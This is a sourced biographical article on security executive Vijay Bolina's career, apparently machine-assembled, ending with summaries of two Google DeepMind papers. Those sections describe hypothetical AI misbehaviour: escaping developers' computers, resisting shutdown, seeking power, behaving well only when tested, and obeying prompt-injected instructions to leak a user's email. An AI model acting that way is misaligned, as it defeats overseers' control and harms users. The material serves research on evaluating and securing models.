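# Vijay Bolina's career in security, from incident response to Google DeepMind

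## What did Vijay Bolina do before joining DeepMind?

Vijay Bolina is a computer security executive who ran security at DeepMind, Google's London artificial intelligence laboratory, which later became Google DeepMind. Before joining in December 2019, he worked for three American companies: Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor; Mandiant, which investigates computer break-ins; and Blackhawk Network, which distributes gift cards.

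### What the jobs involve

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data. When Blackhawk Network hired a later CISO, Selim Aissi, in January 2022, it listed the duties as security strategy, engineering, infrastructure and governance, along with business continuity (keeping the company running through an outage or an attack) and third-party risk (risk from suppliers and partners). Much of this work is deciding which risks to spend money on and which to accept.

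A chief information officer (CIO) is the executive who runs an organisation's information technology, including its networks, staff computers, and payroll and sales software. The CIO and the CISO depend on each other but often disagree. A CIO wants systems that work and stay up, while a CISO may want to add a step to every login or take a server offline for an urgent repair. Some companies, including Blackhawk, have given both jobs to one person, who has to balance these needs. The Org's *Pavi Ramamurthy*, a profile of another of Bolina's successors, lists Ramamurthy as both CISO and CIO, in charge of information security, fraud and risk, corporate IT and business systems.

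Incident response means investigating a break-in, removing the attacker and restoring the affected systems. Responders usually begin by preserving evidence, such as login records and copies of disks, and use it to work out how the attacker got in, which machines and accounts the attacker reached and what data was stolen. Then they shut the attacker out, ideally everywhere at once, because an attacker who still had another way in would know they had been detected. After that, they rebuild machines and replace passwords. Commercial responders also sell services beyond this technical work. Google Cloud's *Tackle breaches confidently*, the sales page for Mandiant's current service, lists preparation before an incident and crisis management during one.

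### Education and Booz Allen Hamilton

Almost all the public information about Bolina's life before 2016 comes from short career profiles without dates. The fullest is *Vijay B* on The Org, a website that publishes company organisation charts. It lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of California, Davis, a master's in the same subject from George Washington University, and management studies at the Anderson School of Management at the University of California, Los Angeles. An older profile on The Org lists the same two degrees but not the management studies.

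The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because profile sites tend to draw on what people write about themselves, and several matching profiles may share a single source. Nothing here gives a reason to doubt the degrees, but the agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

A third profile, me.sh's *Vijay Bolina*, describes the UCLA course more specifically, as corporate governance and risk management, but it is much less trustworthy. The text reads as machine-written and credits Bolina with "groundbreaking practices" at Blackhawk without describing any. It ends with a list of suggested questions, one of which presupposes an employer that the rest of the profile never mentions. The course title may well be right, but this profile isn't enough to confirm it.

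Booz Allen Hamilton is a Virginia consulting firm that does most of its business with the US federal government, including the military and the intelligence agencies. Bolina's short biography says the work there involved systems to protect the US government from nation-state attackers, meaning hacking groups that work for or are backed by a government. It is unclear how senior the post was. The Org's newer profile mentions "executive positions", but the phrase covers Booz Allen, Mandiant, Blackhawk and an industry association together, so it is poor evidence about any one of them.

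Which agencies Bolina worked for, and on which systems, is not public. Such work is often classified, which may be the only reason the biography has so little about it. The general problem of defending a government is easier to describe. Most criminals want money and don't much care whose, so a company can protect itself fairly well by being harder to rob than other companies. But an intelligence service that wants a particular ministry's correspondence won't switch to an easier target, and its salaried staff can keep trying for years. Anyone defending a government therefore has to expect some attempts to succeed, and has to put as much effort into detecting intruders as into keeping them out.

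### Mandiant

Bolina's next employer made its living from attacks that had already succeeded. Kevin Mandia founded Mandiant in 2004, and FireEye, a maker of security products, bought it in December 2013, according to Google Cloud's *Kevin Mandia*, an official biography. By the time of the sale the firm had grown to nearly 500 employees and more than $100 million in revenue, and Lafayette College, in a note on Mandia for its events calendar, called it the leading provider of security incident management. (Google bought the business in 2022, so Bolina's former employer ended up inside the same group as DeepMind.)

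According to Bolina's biography, the Mandiant work dealt with data breaches. The older profile on The Org lists the title as managing principal, which no other source confirms. In consulting, that title usually means a senior person who leads client work and is responsible for it, but the profile doesn't describe what Bolina's role involved.

Consultants in this business work on networks they have never seen, sometimes while the attacker is still inside, and they have to tell frightened executives what happened before they have all the evidence. CapitalG's *Charles Carmakal*, a biography of Mandiant's chief technology officer published by one of Google's investment funds, describes responders and consultants who have helped thousands of organisations with breaches by foreign governments and organised criminals. Bolina would have been familiar with attacks by foreign governments from Booz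 Allen, while organised crime was closer to what he dealt with next, at Blackhawk.

The same biography lists the cases that made Mandiant famous outside the industry: the discovery of the SolarWinds attack in 2020, in which intruders hid their code in a software company's updates; the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in 2021; and the 2024 attack on the American health payments company Change Healthcare. Bolina had left Mandiant years before the first of them, so none was part of Bolina's own work. Bolina's profiles don't name any earlier breaches either, which is not unusual, since companies that have suffered a break-in rarely want the investigators to advertise it.

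The dates of Bolina's time at Mandiant are also missing. One source says Bolina started at Blackhawk in April 2016. If so, Bolina had left Mandiant by about then. It is not known whether Bolina joined Mandiant before its sale to FireEye, when it was an independent specialist firm, or afterward, when it was a division of a much larger company.

### Blackhawk Network

With Blackhawk the record improves, because companies put out press releases and some of them carry dates.

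Blackhawk Network started in 2001 with gift cards in grocery stores, and it connects the brands that issue the cards with the shops that sell them. Blackhawk Network (2016) said it managed and distributed gift cards, prepaid telephone products and financial products. Its shares then traded on the Nasdaq exchange. The investment firms Silver Lake and P2 Capital Partners took it over in 2018 in a deal worth $3.5 billion, according to Finovate, a financial technology publication. In 2020, Finovate reported that the company worked with more than 1,000 brands and was in more than 200,000 shops across 28 countries.

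Gift card companies like Blackhawk attract thieves because anyone who has a card's number and code can generally spend it without proving who they are, and the money is hard to recover afterwards. Arkose Labs, which sold fraud protection to Blackhawk, described Blackhawk's security team as focused on minimising fraud. Arkose had a commercial reason to emphasise fraud, but the description fits the business.

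The other half of the problem was controlling access to Blackhawk's systems. Business customers and partners logged in through web portals, and a thief who took over one of their accounts could pass for a trusted company. The main source on how Bolina dealt with this is Okta's *Blackhawk Network helps brands better serve their customers*, an undated marketing piece from a company that sells login systems. It is careless in places, giving the number of Blackhawk's offices as more than 30, more than 70 and more than 35 on the same page. It is useful because it quotes Bolina, as CISO, at some length about what was wrong and what the team did.

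Blackhawk had grown by buying other companies. Each purchase brought new staff who needed accounts, and some also brought new financial regulations to satisfy. Bolina told Okta that across the company's products and user databases, "there were very different policies in place from a password complexity standpoint". This was a serious problem because an attacker needs to get past only the weakest policy, and a security team that can't see all its users in one place will struggle to notice unusual activity on an account.

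Bolina chose Okta's products and began with Blackhawk's own staff, around 3,500 people. Single sign-on replaced their separate application passwords with one login. Multi-factor authentication added a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, and the team could set different rules for people inside and outside the company's offices. Once this was working for employees, Bolina's team extended it to customers and partners, who got a single portal for Blackhawk's products. Bolina also described investing heavily in applying the same approach to the company's APIs, which let partners' computers connect directly to Blackhawk's without a person logging in.

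The general idea behind this is what the industry calls Zero Trust, which means that a system should not trust a user merely because the user is already inside the company's network. Older defences checked users strictly when they entered the network but did few checks after that. This approach suits a network with a clear boundary, and a company with staff in more than 25 countries and partners logging in from anywhere has no obvious one. Bolina explained to Okta that under Zero Trust, identity matters for knowing both who is asking for access and where the request comes from, whether the user is inside or outside the network.

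The firmest date in Bolina's career before DeepMind is 2 April 2019, when Okta issued a press release, *Risk-based authentication hinders threat actors while streamlining user experience*, that quoted him as Blackhawk's CISO. The product it announced used machine learning to build a profile of each user's usual device, location, internet address and way of typing. The software would estimate the risk of every new login by comparing it with that profile and with warning signs from Okta's other customers, such as an address with a bad record. It would require a stronger check for strange logins and let normal ones through with little fuss, to reduce the burden of security on people doing nothing unusual.

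Bolina's comment tied the product to "brand trust" and to secure access for Blackhawk's partners. It shouldn't carry too much weight, because communications staff often draft such quotations. The product was also still in beta testing, so the endorsement doesn't establish that Blackhawk was already using it. Together, the two documents are decent evidence of what Bolina was working on, but they don't show how well it worked, since Okta gave no figures in either for fraud or stolen accounts at Blackhawk before and after the changes.

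The only start date for Bolina at Blackhawk, April 2016, comes from Comparably's *Vijay B*, a page on a site where employees rate their employers. The page lists Bolina as CISO, but that may be the title Bolina held when the page went up, not the one Bolina started with. Two months after that date, Blackhawk Network appointed a new chief technology officer, Sachin Dhawan, responsible for all its technology, including security. This suggests that security came under Dhawan at the time, though the announcement doesn't mention Bolina or a CISO.

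The CIO post is harder to date. The older profile on The Org gives Bolina's title at Blackhawk as senior vice president and CIO, and doesn't mention the CISO post. Christine Vonderach was CIO when Pay Magazine (2014) interviewed her, before Bolina's time. Leila Pourhashemi was CIO by February 2021, when Blackhawk Network listed its technology leaders in another announcement. Bolina must have been CIO between the two, before moving to DeepMind at the end of 2019. Okta used only the CISO title in April 2019, and the public dates don't show why. Bolina may have become CIO later, in the last months at the company, or may have held both posts, with Okta choosing the title that suited a press release about security.

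Bolina and Selim Aissi have both been described in print as former CISOs of Blackhawk Network, and both descriptions are right. Bolina held the post in April 2019, and Aissi took it in January 2022, a little over two years after Bolina had left. Blackhawk did not name a predecessor when it announced Aissi's appointment, so it is unclear who ran its security in between.

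## What posts has Bolina held at DeepMind, alongside it and since?

Bolina became CISO of DeepMind in December 2019. Both career profiles on The Org give that month, which fits the press release that still had Bolina at Blackhawk that April. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* interview with John Flynn, another DeepMind security executive.

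No public account explains how or why DeepMind recruited Bolina, whose last employer distributed gift cards. DeepMind had hired a senior security person at least once before. Business Insider's *Google DeepMind has a new head of security* reported that Ben Laurie, a veteran Google engineer, had joined as head of security and transparency. Laurie's title was different from Bolina's, and no public source connects the two appointments, so it is unclear whether Bolina succeeded him.

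### Titles at DeepMind

In April 2023 DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another of Google's AI research divisions, and became Google DeepMind. Profiles that list Bolina as CISO of Google DeepMind from December 2019 use the later name for the whole period. It is unclear whether Bolina's job expanded after the merger to cover former Google Brain staff.

Bolina has had two other titles at DeepMind, head of cybersecurity research and senior director of engineering, but the sources don't date either one. The research title is better supported, because *New plans to supercharge UK cyber sector*, a UK government press release of 18 June 2025, lists Bolina as both CISO and head of cybersecurity research. Bolina apparently held those two posts at once. The engineering title appears only in the newer profile on The Org, which doesn't describe it. It may be a grade rather than a separate job.

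### Protecting the laboratory and studying the risks of AI

Half of the job was protecting the laboratory itself, and much of that work is the same at any company. An AI laboratory also needs AI security, which means protecting its models, their training data and the systems around them from theft, tampering and misuse. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets the result of very expensive training for nothing, and the laboratory can't undo the theft by changing a password. Flynn told SecurityWeek that the threats are mostly old ones, including nation-state attacks, extortion and the theft of intellectual property, and that AI is changing how attackers carry them out.

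There is little evidence of how Bolina went about this. The newer profile on The Org credits Bolina with setting up an AI security and privacy team, but gives neither the team's size nor the year it was established. me.sh refers to "comprehensive security protocols", which could describe the work of almost any CISO.

The other half of Bolina's job was research. His speaker biography for the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry meeting, describes this as leading work on safety, abuse, security and privacy risks in new AI systems. These risks overlap but are distinct. A model that repeats someone's personal details from its training data has a privacy problem. A criminal who uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails is abusing it, even though the model may be working as designed. A security problem arises when an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model follows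 them. Safety is the broadest of the four terms and includes harm that nobody intended.

The older profile on The Org describes similar duties, with Bolina overseeing "research and engineering efforts to ensure AI safety and privacy". It also connects the cybersecurity research to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across many fields. DeepMind aims to build AGI in the long term, so a research group there has reason to study attacks on systems that don't exist yet.

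Most CISOs don't run a research group. At Blackhawk, Bolina could buy a login system from Okta because enough companies needed one to support a market. Defences for AI models are much less settled. Flynn told SecurityWeek that part of the difficulty is that older software is more or less deterministic, while an AI model often gives different answers to the same prompt. This makes testing harder, because a model that refuses a dangerous request once may agree to it on the next try. Flynn said that he has scientists on his team, and that its projects include finding flaws in code, repairing them automatically and getting AI to write more secure code. He didn't say who ran those projects, so they are evidence of what Google DeepMind's security staff were doing around 2025, but not of what Bolina did personally. Bolina gives his own account of the work in podcasts and a co-authored paper from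 2023.

### John Flynn's appointment

Flynn became vice president of security at Google DeepMind in May 2024. He had managed Google's security operations team from 2005 to 2011, and later worked as director of information security at Facebook, CISO at Uber and a CISO at Amazon. He told SecurityWeek that he joined because AI was the most important new technology in a long time and he wanted to help make it safe.

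Bolina still had the CISO title in June 2025, according to a UK government list from that month. Google DeepMind therefore seems to have had a CISO and a vice president of security at the same time for at least thirteen months.

How the two posts related is not public. SecurityWeek's interview with Flynn, about a year after he started, doesn't mention Bolina. It gives Flynn's title as vice president of security in most places and vice president of security and privacy in the headline. Readers could easily mistake his title for CISO, because the interview belongs to a series about CISOs and Flynn talks in it about "my personal brand of CISO".

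A vice president usually outranks a senior director, but the titles alone don't show that Bolina reported to Flynn or that Flynn took over any of his work. A company may hire a more senior executive above an existing CISO or divide security between two people, and the titles would look much the same in either case.

### The end of the CISO post

Bolina stopped being CISO in August 2025, according to the newer profile on The Org, which is the only source for the date. The profile does not mention Bolina leaving the company. It lists the research and engineering titles separately, without dates, so Bolina may have given up one post and kept another.

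There is some reason to trust the August date, because the profile's other dates fit the public record fairly well. December 2019 is consistent with Bolina's last public appearance as Blackhawk's CISO. The profile's start date for a British government advisory board, March 2025, falls between the application deadline and the announcement of the members. The government's list of members also named Bolina as CISO two months before the post supposedly ended, which is consistent with the August date.

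Several pages still give Bolina's old title, but they may predate the change. The Org's *NightDragon*, an organisation chart for an investment firm that Bolina advised, lists Bolina as CISO of Google DeepMind but has no date. The older profile on The Org lists Bolina as "currently" in the post and also mentions the government board. If Bolina joined the board in March 2025, the profile could date from the five months when Bolina held both positions.

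Whether Bolina stayed at Google DeepMind in another job is less clear. The headline of the me.sh profile is "AI & Security @ Google DeepMind", which would fit a move to another job within the company. But the page is undated, and it lists a past job at Microsoft that neither profile on The Org includes.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, still listed Bolina at Google DeepMind on its *AI Safety Initiative* page in mid-2026. The association evidently doesn't keep the list current, so this isn't good evidence that he still worked there. The same list had Phil Venables at Google Cloud, although SecurityWeek's *Former Google Cloud CISO Phil Venables Joins Ballistic Ventures* reported that he had moved to a venture capital firm.

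Bolina probably stopped being CISO in or around August 2025, but the evidence isn't strong enough to say whether that meant leaving Google DeepMind or changing jobs within it. No statement by Bolina, the company or a later employer has come to light that would settle the matter.

### The UK Government Cyber Advisory Board

Bolina's best-documented outside role is a seat on the Government Cyber Advisory Board, a group of external experts who advise the British government on protecting its own systems. The government confirmed his appointment in a June 2025 press release that names 21 people. The co-chairs are Daniel Cuthbert, head of cybersecurity research at the bank Santander, and Bella Powell, the government's cyber director. Other members come from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the defence company BAE Systems and several universities. Google has a second member, Ian Thompson, who advises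 governments in the Middle East and North Africa.

The board serves the Government Cyber Security Strategy, launched in January 2022, which aims for every public sector organisation to be resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. A town council, for example, would have to fix flaws the security industry already knows about, but wouldn't have to withstand a new technique from a foreign intelligence service. Fixing known flaws across the whole public sector is still a large job.

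The Cabinet Office first sought members for the board in 2022, according to *Applications open for the Government Cyber Security Advisory Board membership*, a notice from the technology trade association techUK. The board, which followed a panel of outsiders that had helped develop the strategy, began work in October 2022. Two years later, the government looked for new members. Powell (2024), in *Calling all cyber security professionals*, asked especially for experts in AI, offensive cyber (breaking into systems), incident response and digital forensics. Bolina had a background in at least two of these, from DeepMind and Mandiant.

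*Government Cyber Advisory Board*, the UK government's official call for members, asked for a CV and a cover letter of up to 1,000 words by 1 December 2024. The government sought individuals rather than organisations, but welcomed people who could draw on their employers' experience, so a seat would not obviously depend on staying in the same job. Powell also asked readers to pass the appeal on, and it is unclear whether Bolina applied unprompted or at someone's suggestion.

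Members meet quarterly, and smaller groups meet informally in between. The board's objectives are to keep the government on track for 2030, suggest ways of reaching the strategy's 24 intended outcomes, and warn of possible problems. The board only advises, and the government is responsible for carrying out its advice. Asif Matadar, a member since the beginning, said in the June 2025 press release that the board had already brought "concrete improvements", but the release gives no examples. It quotes seven members but not Bolina, so there is no public record of what Bolina has contributed.

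The March 2025 start date comes only from The Org. The government's release lists everyone as a new member, including Matadar, so the list alone doesn't prove that Bolina joined in 2025. The Org also places the board at the Cabinet Office, which was correct in March. On 3 June the prime minister moved responsibility for public sector cybersecurity to the Government Digital Service, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to techUK's *DSIT Assumes Responsibility for Government and Public Sector Cyber Security*. The newer profile lists the CISO post as past and the board seat as current, so Bolina seems to have stayed on the board after August 2025.

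### The Cloud Security Alliance

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, also lists Bolina on its website as a member of the Executive Leadership Council of its AI Safety Initiative. The council has 12 members, including Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief security officer, and people from OpenAI, Microsoft and the US government's cybersecurity agency. Its task is to set a direction for good practice in AI.

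Cloud Security Alliance (2023) announced the initiative on 12 December 2023, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. It was meant to give organisations of any size guidelines and tools for using AI safely, starting with generative AI. By the launch, more than 1,500 experts had joined, and working groups on technology and risk, governance and compliance, controls, and organisational responsibilities had begun meeting. Venables spoke for Google in the announcement, which doesn't mention Bolina, who may have been on the council from the start or joined later.

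The profiles describe this role badly. The newer profile on The Org lists the Alliance among Bolina's "executive positions", which makes a council seat sound like a management job. The older one puts Bolina on the executive committee of the "AI Security Alliance". That is probably the same council under a garbled name, since the Cloud Security Alliance also calls the council the Executive Committee. If so, Bolina was on it before August 2025, because the older profile still lists Bolina as CISO.

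### Investment firms and CYGNVS

Bolina's other advisory roles appear only on profile sites, without confirmation from the firms.

NightDragon invests in established security and privacy companies. The older profile on The Org lists Bolina as a venture advisor at the firm. The site's chart of NightDragon puts Bolina under "Managing Directors", but it also puts security executives from Bosch and the insurer Cigna there, so the heading looks like a layout error. The older profile also lists Bolina as DeepMind's current CISO, so the advisory role apparently began before that post ended.

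Members of NightDragon's Advisory Council advise companies the firm has invested in, help them sell their products and help judge possible new investments, according to CIO Influence, a trade news site. In return they get contacts, an early look at new technology and a chance of future directorships. Bolina's title suggests work of this kind, although the profile doesn't mention the council.

YL Ventures backs Israeli cybersecurity companies at a much earlier stage. YL Ventures (2020) announced that its Venture Advisory Board had grown to more than 85 security executives, so membership is less exclusive than it might sound. On a recruiting page, *The YLV Cybersecurity Advisory Board Powered by Expert Guidance*, the firm promises founders early criticism of their products and plans from people who have bought and used security software. Some advisors are also potential customers. One of them,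 Doug Graham of the translation company Lionbridge, values the chance to shape young companies and use their technology. Advising companies one might buy from is an obvious conflict of interest for a CISO to manage, though there is no sign that it caused a problem for Bolina.

The only source for Bolina's role as an adviser to YL Ventures is a me.sh profile, which also lists Bolina as an investor in several unnamed firms. Given the profile's other faults, the YL Ventures role is plausible but unconfirmed, and the evidence for the investments is even weaker.

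CYGNVS, a California company, is closer to Bolina's old work in incident response. It sells an "out-of-band" platform, which runs separately from a company's own network. After a break-in, staff may be unable to use their email or suspect that the attacker is reading it, so they need somewhere else to organise the response. CYGNVS (2026) announced a version for crises caused by a company's own AI systems, such as leaked data or an AI agent that gets out of control.

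The newer profile on The Org lists Bolina as an advisor to CYGNVS without a start date. Its text was evidently written after the CISO post ended, which shows only that Bolina had the advisory role by the time it was written. Both this role and the one at YL Ventures could have started before or after August 2025, and none of Bolina's outside roles has a confirmed start date after that month.

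## What do Bolina's papers and talks show about the work at DeepMind?

Bolina co-wrote at least two papers at Google DeepMind and spoke publicly about AI security several times between 2022 and 2024. The papers contain detailed arguments, but Bolina is one of many authors. The talks would be better evidence of Bolina's own views, but little of what Bolina said in them is in print apart from a few quotations in the trade press.

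### Testing AI models for extreme risks

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) argues that AI developers should test whether their models could cause a disaster and whether the models would be inclined to. Bolina is one of its 21 authors, ten of whom are from Google DeepMind. The others include OpenAI and Anthropic staff and the well-known researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Bolina was willing to sign the paper, but because its arguments are joint, they don't show which parts Bolina wrote.

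The case starts from the fact that general-purpose models learn their abilities during training, including some their developers didn't expect. A company could therefore unintentionally build a model that is good at breaking into computers. A criminal might misuse that ability, or the model might use it harmfully without being asked, because training had given it the wrong goals.

When the paper came out in May 2023, developers already tested models for racial and gender bias, toxic language and the copying of copyrighted text. Very few tests covered what Shevlane and colleagues call extreme risks, meaning tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on the scale of a war between states. They cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.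 Researchers could agree with that without thinking such a catastrophe likely, but the figure shows that the worry was not limited to a fringe.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. The paper lists nine such abilities, including cyberattacks, deception, political strategy, help with building weapons, and "self-proliferation", which covers escaping from the developer's computers and paying for new ones. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. Warning signs include resisting shutdown, seeking power and pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave the model.

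The rule connecting the two tests is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be able to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or its goals are wrong. A model that can't help anyone build a weapon poses little risk of that kind, however it tends to behave. If a model can help, its developer needs strong controls against misuse and strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

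That evidence is harder to get, because a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still behave badly in a situation nobody tried, whereas a single break-in to a test computer is enough to show that a model is capable of it. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model saying it doesn't object to being shut down, which reveals little about what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown. They suggest testing models in many settings, setting traps that give them a chance to misbehave, and studying their internal workings as well as their behaviour.

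The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind was testing whether models could manipulate people, partly through a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Mary Phuong led that project, according to a footnote.

### From test results to decisions

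The tests are meant to change what a company does. Before training a large model, developers would test smaller or earlier models for warning signs and use the results to forecast what the large model might be able to do. They would repeat the tests at intervals during training. Bad enough results would justify delaying or pausing training. The developer could then look for the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model.

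Shevlane and colleagues also advise developers not to promise customers or investors firm release dates. Such promises make it harder for a company to stop training a model.

Developers would release a model gradually, giving more people access as evidence of its safety built up. They would keep testing it after release, because users find new uses for it and developers update it or connect it to new tools. A model used only inside the company may also need testing first, since a coding assistant, for example, could insert subtle security flaws into the engineers' code.

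The company's own staff would do some of the testing, since they know the model best and have the fullest access to it. Ideally they would be independent of the team that built it and report directly to the company's leaders. Outside researchers and independent auditors would do the rest. Developers would also report worrying results to one another and to regulators, so that one company didn't unknowingly repeat another's dangerous experiment.

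The plan is vague about its most important step, which is deciding when to stop a training run. "Sufficiently concerning" results should stop one, but the paper doesn't set a threshold, and a company with a lot of money at stake has an obvious reason to set a high one. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve risky training runs, but only once "mature governance regimes" exist.

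### Securing risky models

The paper's short discussion of security is closest to Bolina's job as CISO. It lists three sources of danger: insiders such as staff and contractors, outsiders ranging from ordinary users to nation-state attackers, and the model itself. Any CISO would be familiar with the first two, but the third is more unusual because the company must plan for the possibility that the software it is protecting will attack its systems.

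Some of the suggested defences are standard security practice. Developers would require two people to approve every change to the systems that train and run a model, which protects against a dishonest employee, and would stage mock attacks on those systems (red teaming). The newer defences guard against the model itself. Developers would run it on separate machines, restrict its access to networks and tools, use AI to help monitor its behaviour, and be able to cut it off quickly if it did something unsafe.

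Shevlane and colleagues offer these as examples of what good practice could include. The list doesn't describe Google DeepMind's own defences, so it can't fill the gap in the public record about how Bolina protected the laboratory.

### What the tests could miss

The paper lists six limitations of testing, although it introduces them as "five limitations". Several concern dangers that a test might miss. A model could become more dangerous by using tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. It could also have abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had been available for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers. Some abilities appear only in larger models, which makes forecasts from smaller ones unreliable.

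Evaluations can also fail if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well only then. Few organisations were equipped to audit models in 2023, and a company might trust a good result too much and release a dangerous model.

Testing can also do harm. A set of questions for measuring a dangerous skill could help somebody train a model in that skill. A company that shares its results may reveal how capable its next model is and push competitors to rush and cut back on safety.

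The most awkward hazard is that developers who keep rejecting training methods whose models fail the tests may end up choosing methods that produce models good at looking safe. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private. This would help keep the questions out of training data, but it wouldn't help against a model that can recognise a test it has never seen. They accept that testing is necessary but not sufficient, which seems right.

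### Malicious uses of AI assistants

Bolina's contribution is easier to identify in the second paper, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), which examines AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The book-length paper has 57 authors, but its chapter on malicious uses lists only five: Mikel Rodriguez, Andrew Trask, Bolina, Geoff Keeling and Iason Gabriel. The chapter is a better guide to Bolina's thinking than the 2023 paper, although it doesn't specify what each of the five contributed.

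Much of the chapter is about criminals using AI assistants. An assistant could study how a company's staff write to each other and then write convincing fraudulent emails in the same style, for thousands of people at once. It could help a novice find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The chapter also describes demonstrations of malicious programs that contact an AI model each time they run and have it rewrite part of their code. Such programs would be hard to detect with antivirus software that looks for known pieces of code.

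The chapter's estimate of AI hacking skills soon became out of date. In April 2024, it described AI assistants for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) as limited to tasks of easy to medium difficulty. By August 2025, the programme of a Las Vegas conference, AI Security Forum (2025), included a talk by Will Pearce, head of the security company Dreadnode. The talk's summary described models as "excelling" at offensive security tasks.

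Assistants can also be the target of attacks. According to the chapter, most cyberattacks exploit a bug, a mistake in the code that a programmer can correct. Attacks on AI models can instead exploit weaknesses that come from how the models work, so there may be no faulty code to fix.

One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. Gabriel and colleagues compare it to an older attack on databases, in which a command is disguised as ordinary input, such as a name typed into a form. Programmers can largely prevent the older attack by keeping commands and data separate. This is much harder with a language model, which receives its instructions and the document it is summarising as one stream of text. The potential damage also grows with what the assistant can do. A manipulated chatbot may give a bad answer, while an assistant with access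 to a user's email could send private messages to the attacker.

An attacker may also be able to steal information by questioning the public version of a model, without breaking in to copy its files. Some attacks of this kind reconstruct the model itself, and others work out whether a particular person's medical records were in the training data. A company that sells access to a model can't simply block questions, because its customers are paying for the answers.

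The last threat in the chapter is manipulation by whoever controls an assistant. People who let an assistant make decisions for them also give its controller some influence. A malicious controller could nudge many users towards bad choices without breaking the law or the terms of service, and the users might never notice.

For defence, the chapter recommends a review before release, monitoring afterwards and access for outside security researchers. It also recommends more ambitious red teaming, in which testers would simulate whole attacks by people with different skills and goals instead of checking whether one prompt can make a model break one rule. They would also target the computer systems behind the model, which the 2023 paper recommended too.

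### Talks and interviews

Bolina's earliest known podcast appearance as DeepMind's CISO was on Cloud Security Podcast by Google, in the 23-minute episode *EP52 Securing AI with DeepMind CISO* (February 2022). According to the episode's description, the hosts planned to ask how securing AI differs from securing other complex, data-heavy business applications, which attacks on AI would come first in real life, and what problems to expect in three to five years. The description doesn't include Bolina's answers.

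Bolina's clearest statements come from a panel at the RSA Conference in San Francisco in April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT. Its title, "Security as Part of Responsible AI: At Home or At Odds", reflected an argument about whether security and ethics are the same problem. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the group Bias Buccaneers, said that security mostly deals with malicious people, while much irresponsible AI comes from well-meaning people who cause harm by accident.

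According to Cybersecurity Dive, Bolina also discussed failures that can occur without an attacker, saying the spread of language models had exposed limitations such as biased patterns in their output and hallucinations (false answers presented as fact). Bolina recommended AI red teams to anyone working with large models or with general-purpose systems connected to several applications, as a way to challenge existing safety and security controls "using an adversarial mindset". This advice is consistent with both papers, and it is firmer evidence of Bolina's own view than they are because it is in Bolina's words.

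Bolina was optimistic about AI as a tool for defenders. TechTarget's *RSAC panel warns AI poses unintended security consequences* (2023) reports that Bolina, speaking as a former incident responder, expected AI to make the work "more efficient and more creative" and much faster. In the same article, Jen Miller-Osborn of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells automation tools, said that automation had cut the company's response time from 40 days to one minute. She was talking mainly about routine decisions, and people still handled the serious incidents. Her example supports Bolina's point about speed more than his point about creativity.

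In May 2024, Bolina joined *Securing the Black Box*, a podcast discussion published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (De la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024). Joel de la Garza, a partner at the firm, hosted Bolina, OpenAI's head of security Matt Knight and Anthropic's CISO Jason Clinton. They discussed how language models were changing attack and defence, including the models' misuse by nation-state attackers. The summary of the discussion doesn't separate the speakers' views, so it shows only the subjects they covered.

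That October, Bolina gave AI Security Podcast a 28-minute interview, *What is AI Native Security?* (2024). The hosts, Caleb Sima and Ashish Rajan, asked about the data used to train models, who can build a large one, and whether AI changes how fast security teams must respond. According to the episode's description, Bolina spoke about the importance of building trust and safety measures directly into models. About four minutes of the interview covered the question in the title. The description doesn't define "AI native security", which could mean protection built into a model or security work designed around AI from the start.

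On 4 November, Bolina discussed the current state and future of AI in cybersecurity on an AI CyberSecurity Podcast panel with Clinton and Kristy Hornland, a cybersecurity director at the accounting firm KPMG.

The subjects changed over these years. In 2022 hosts asked which attacks on AI would appear first. By 2024 they asked what ordinary companies should do about models they were already using, and how attackers were using AI. The most likely reason is ChatGPT, which introduced the public and many companies to language models between those dates. But interviewers chose most of these topics, so the shift is better evidence of what worried the industry than of a change in Bolina's views.

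AI Security Forum's *AI Sec Forum People* lists Bolina under the Las Vegas forum of 7 August 2025 as "Former CISO @ Google DeepMind", although the programme shows no session by Bolina. The description fits the August 2025 end date in Bolina's career profile, but it is weak evidence for the exact month because the organisers could have updated the page later.
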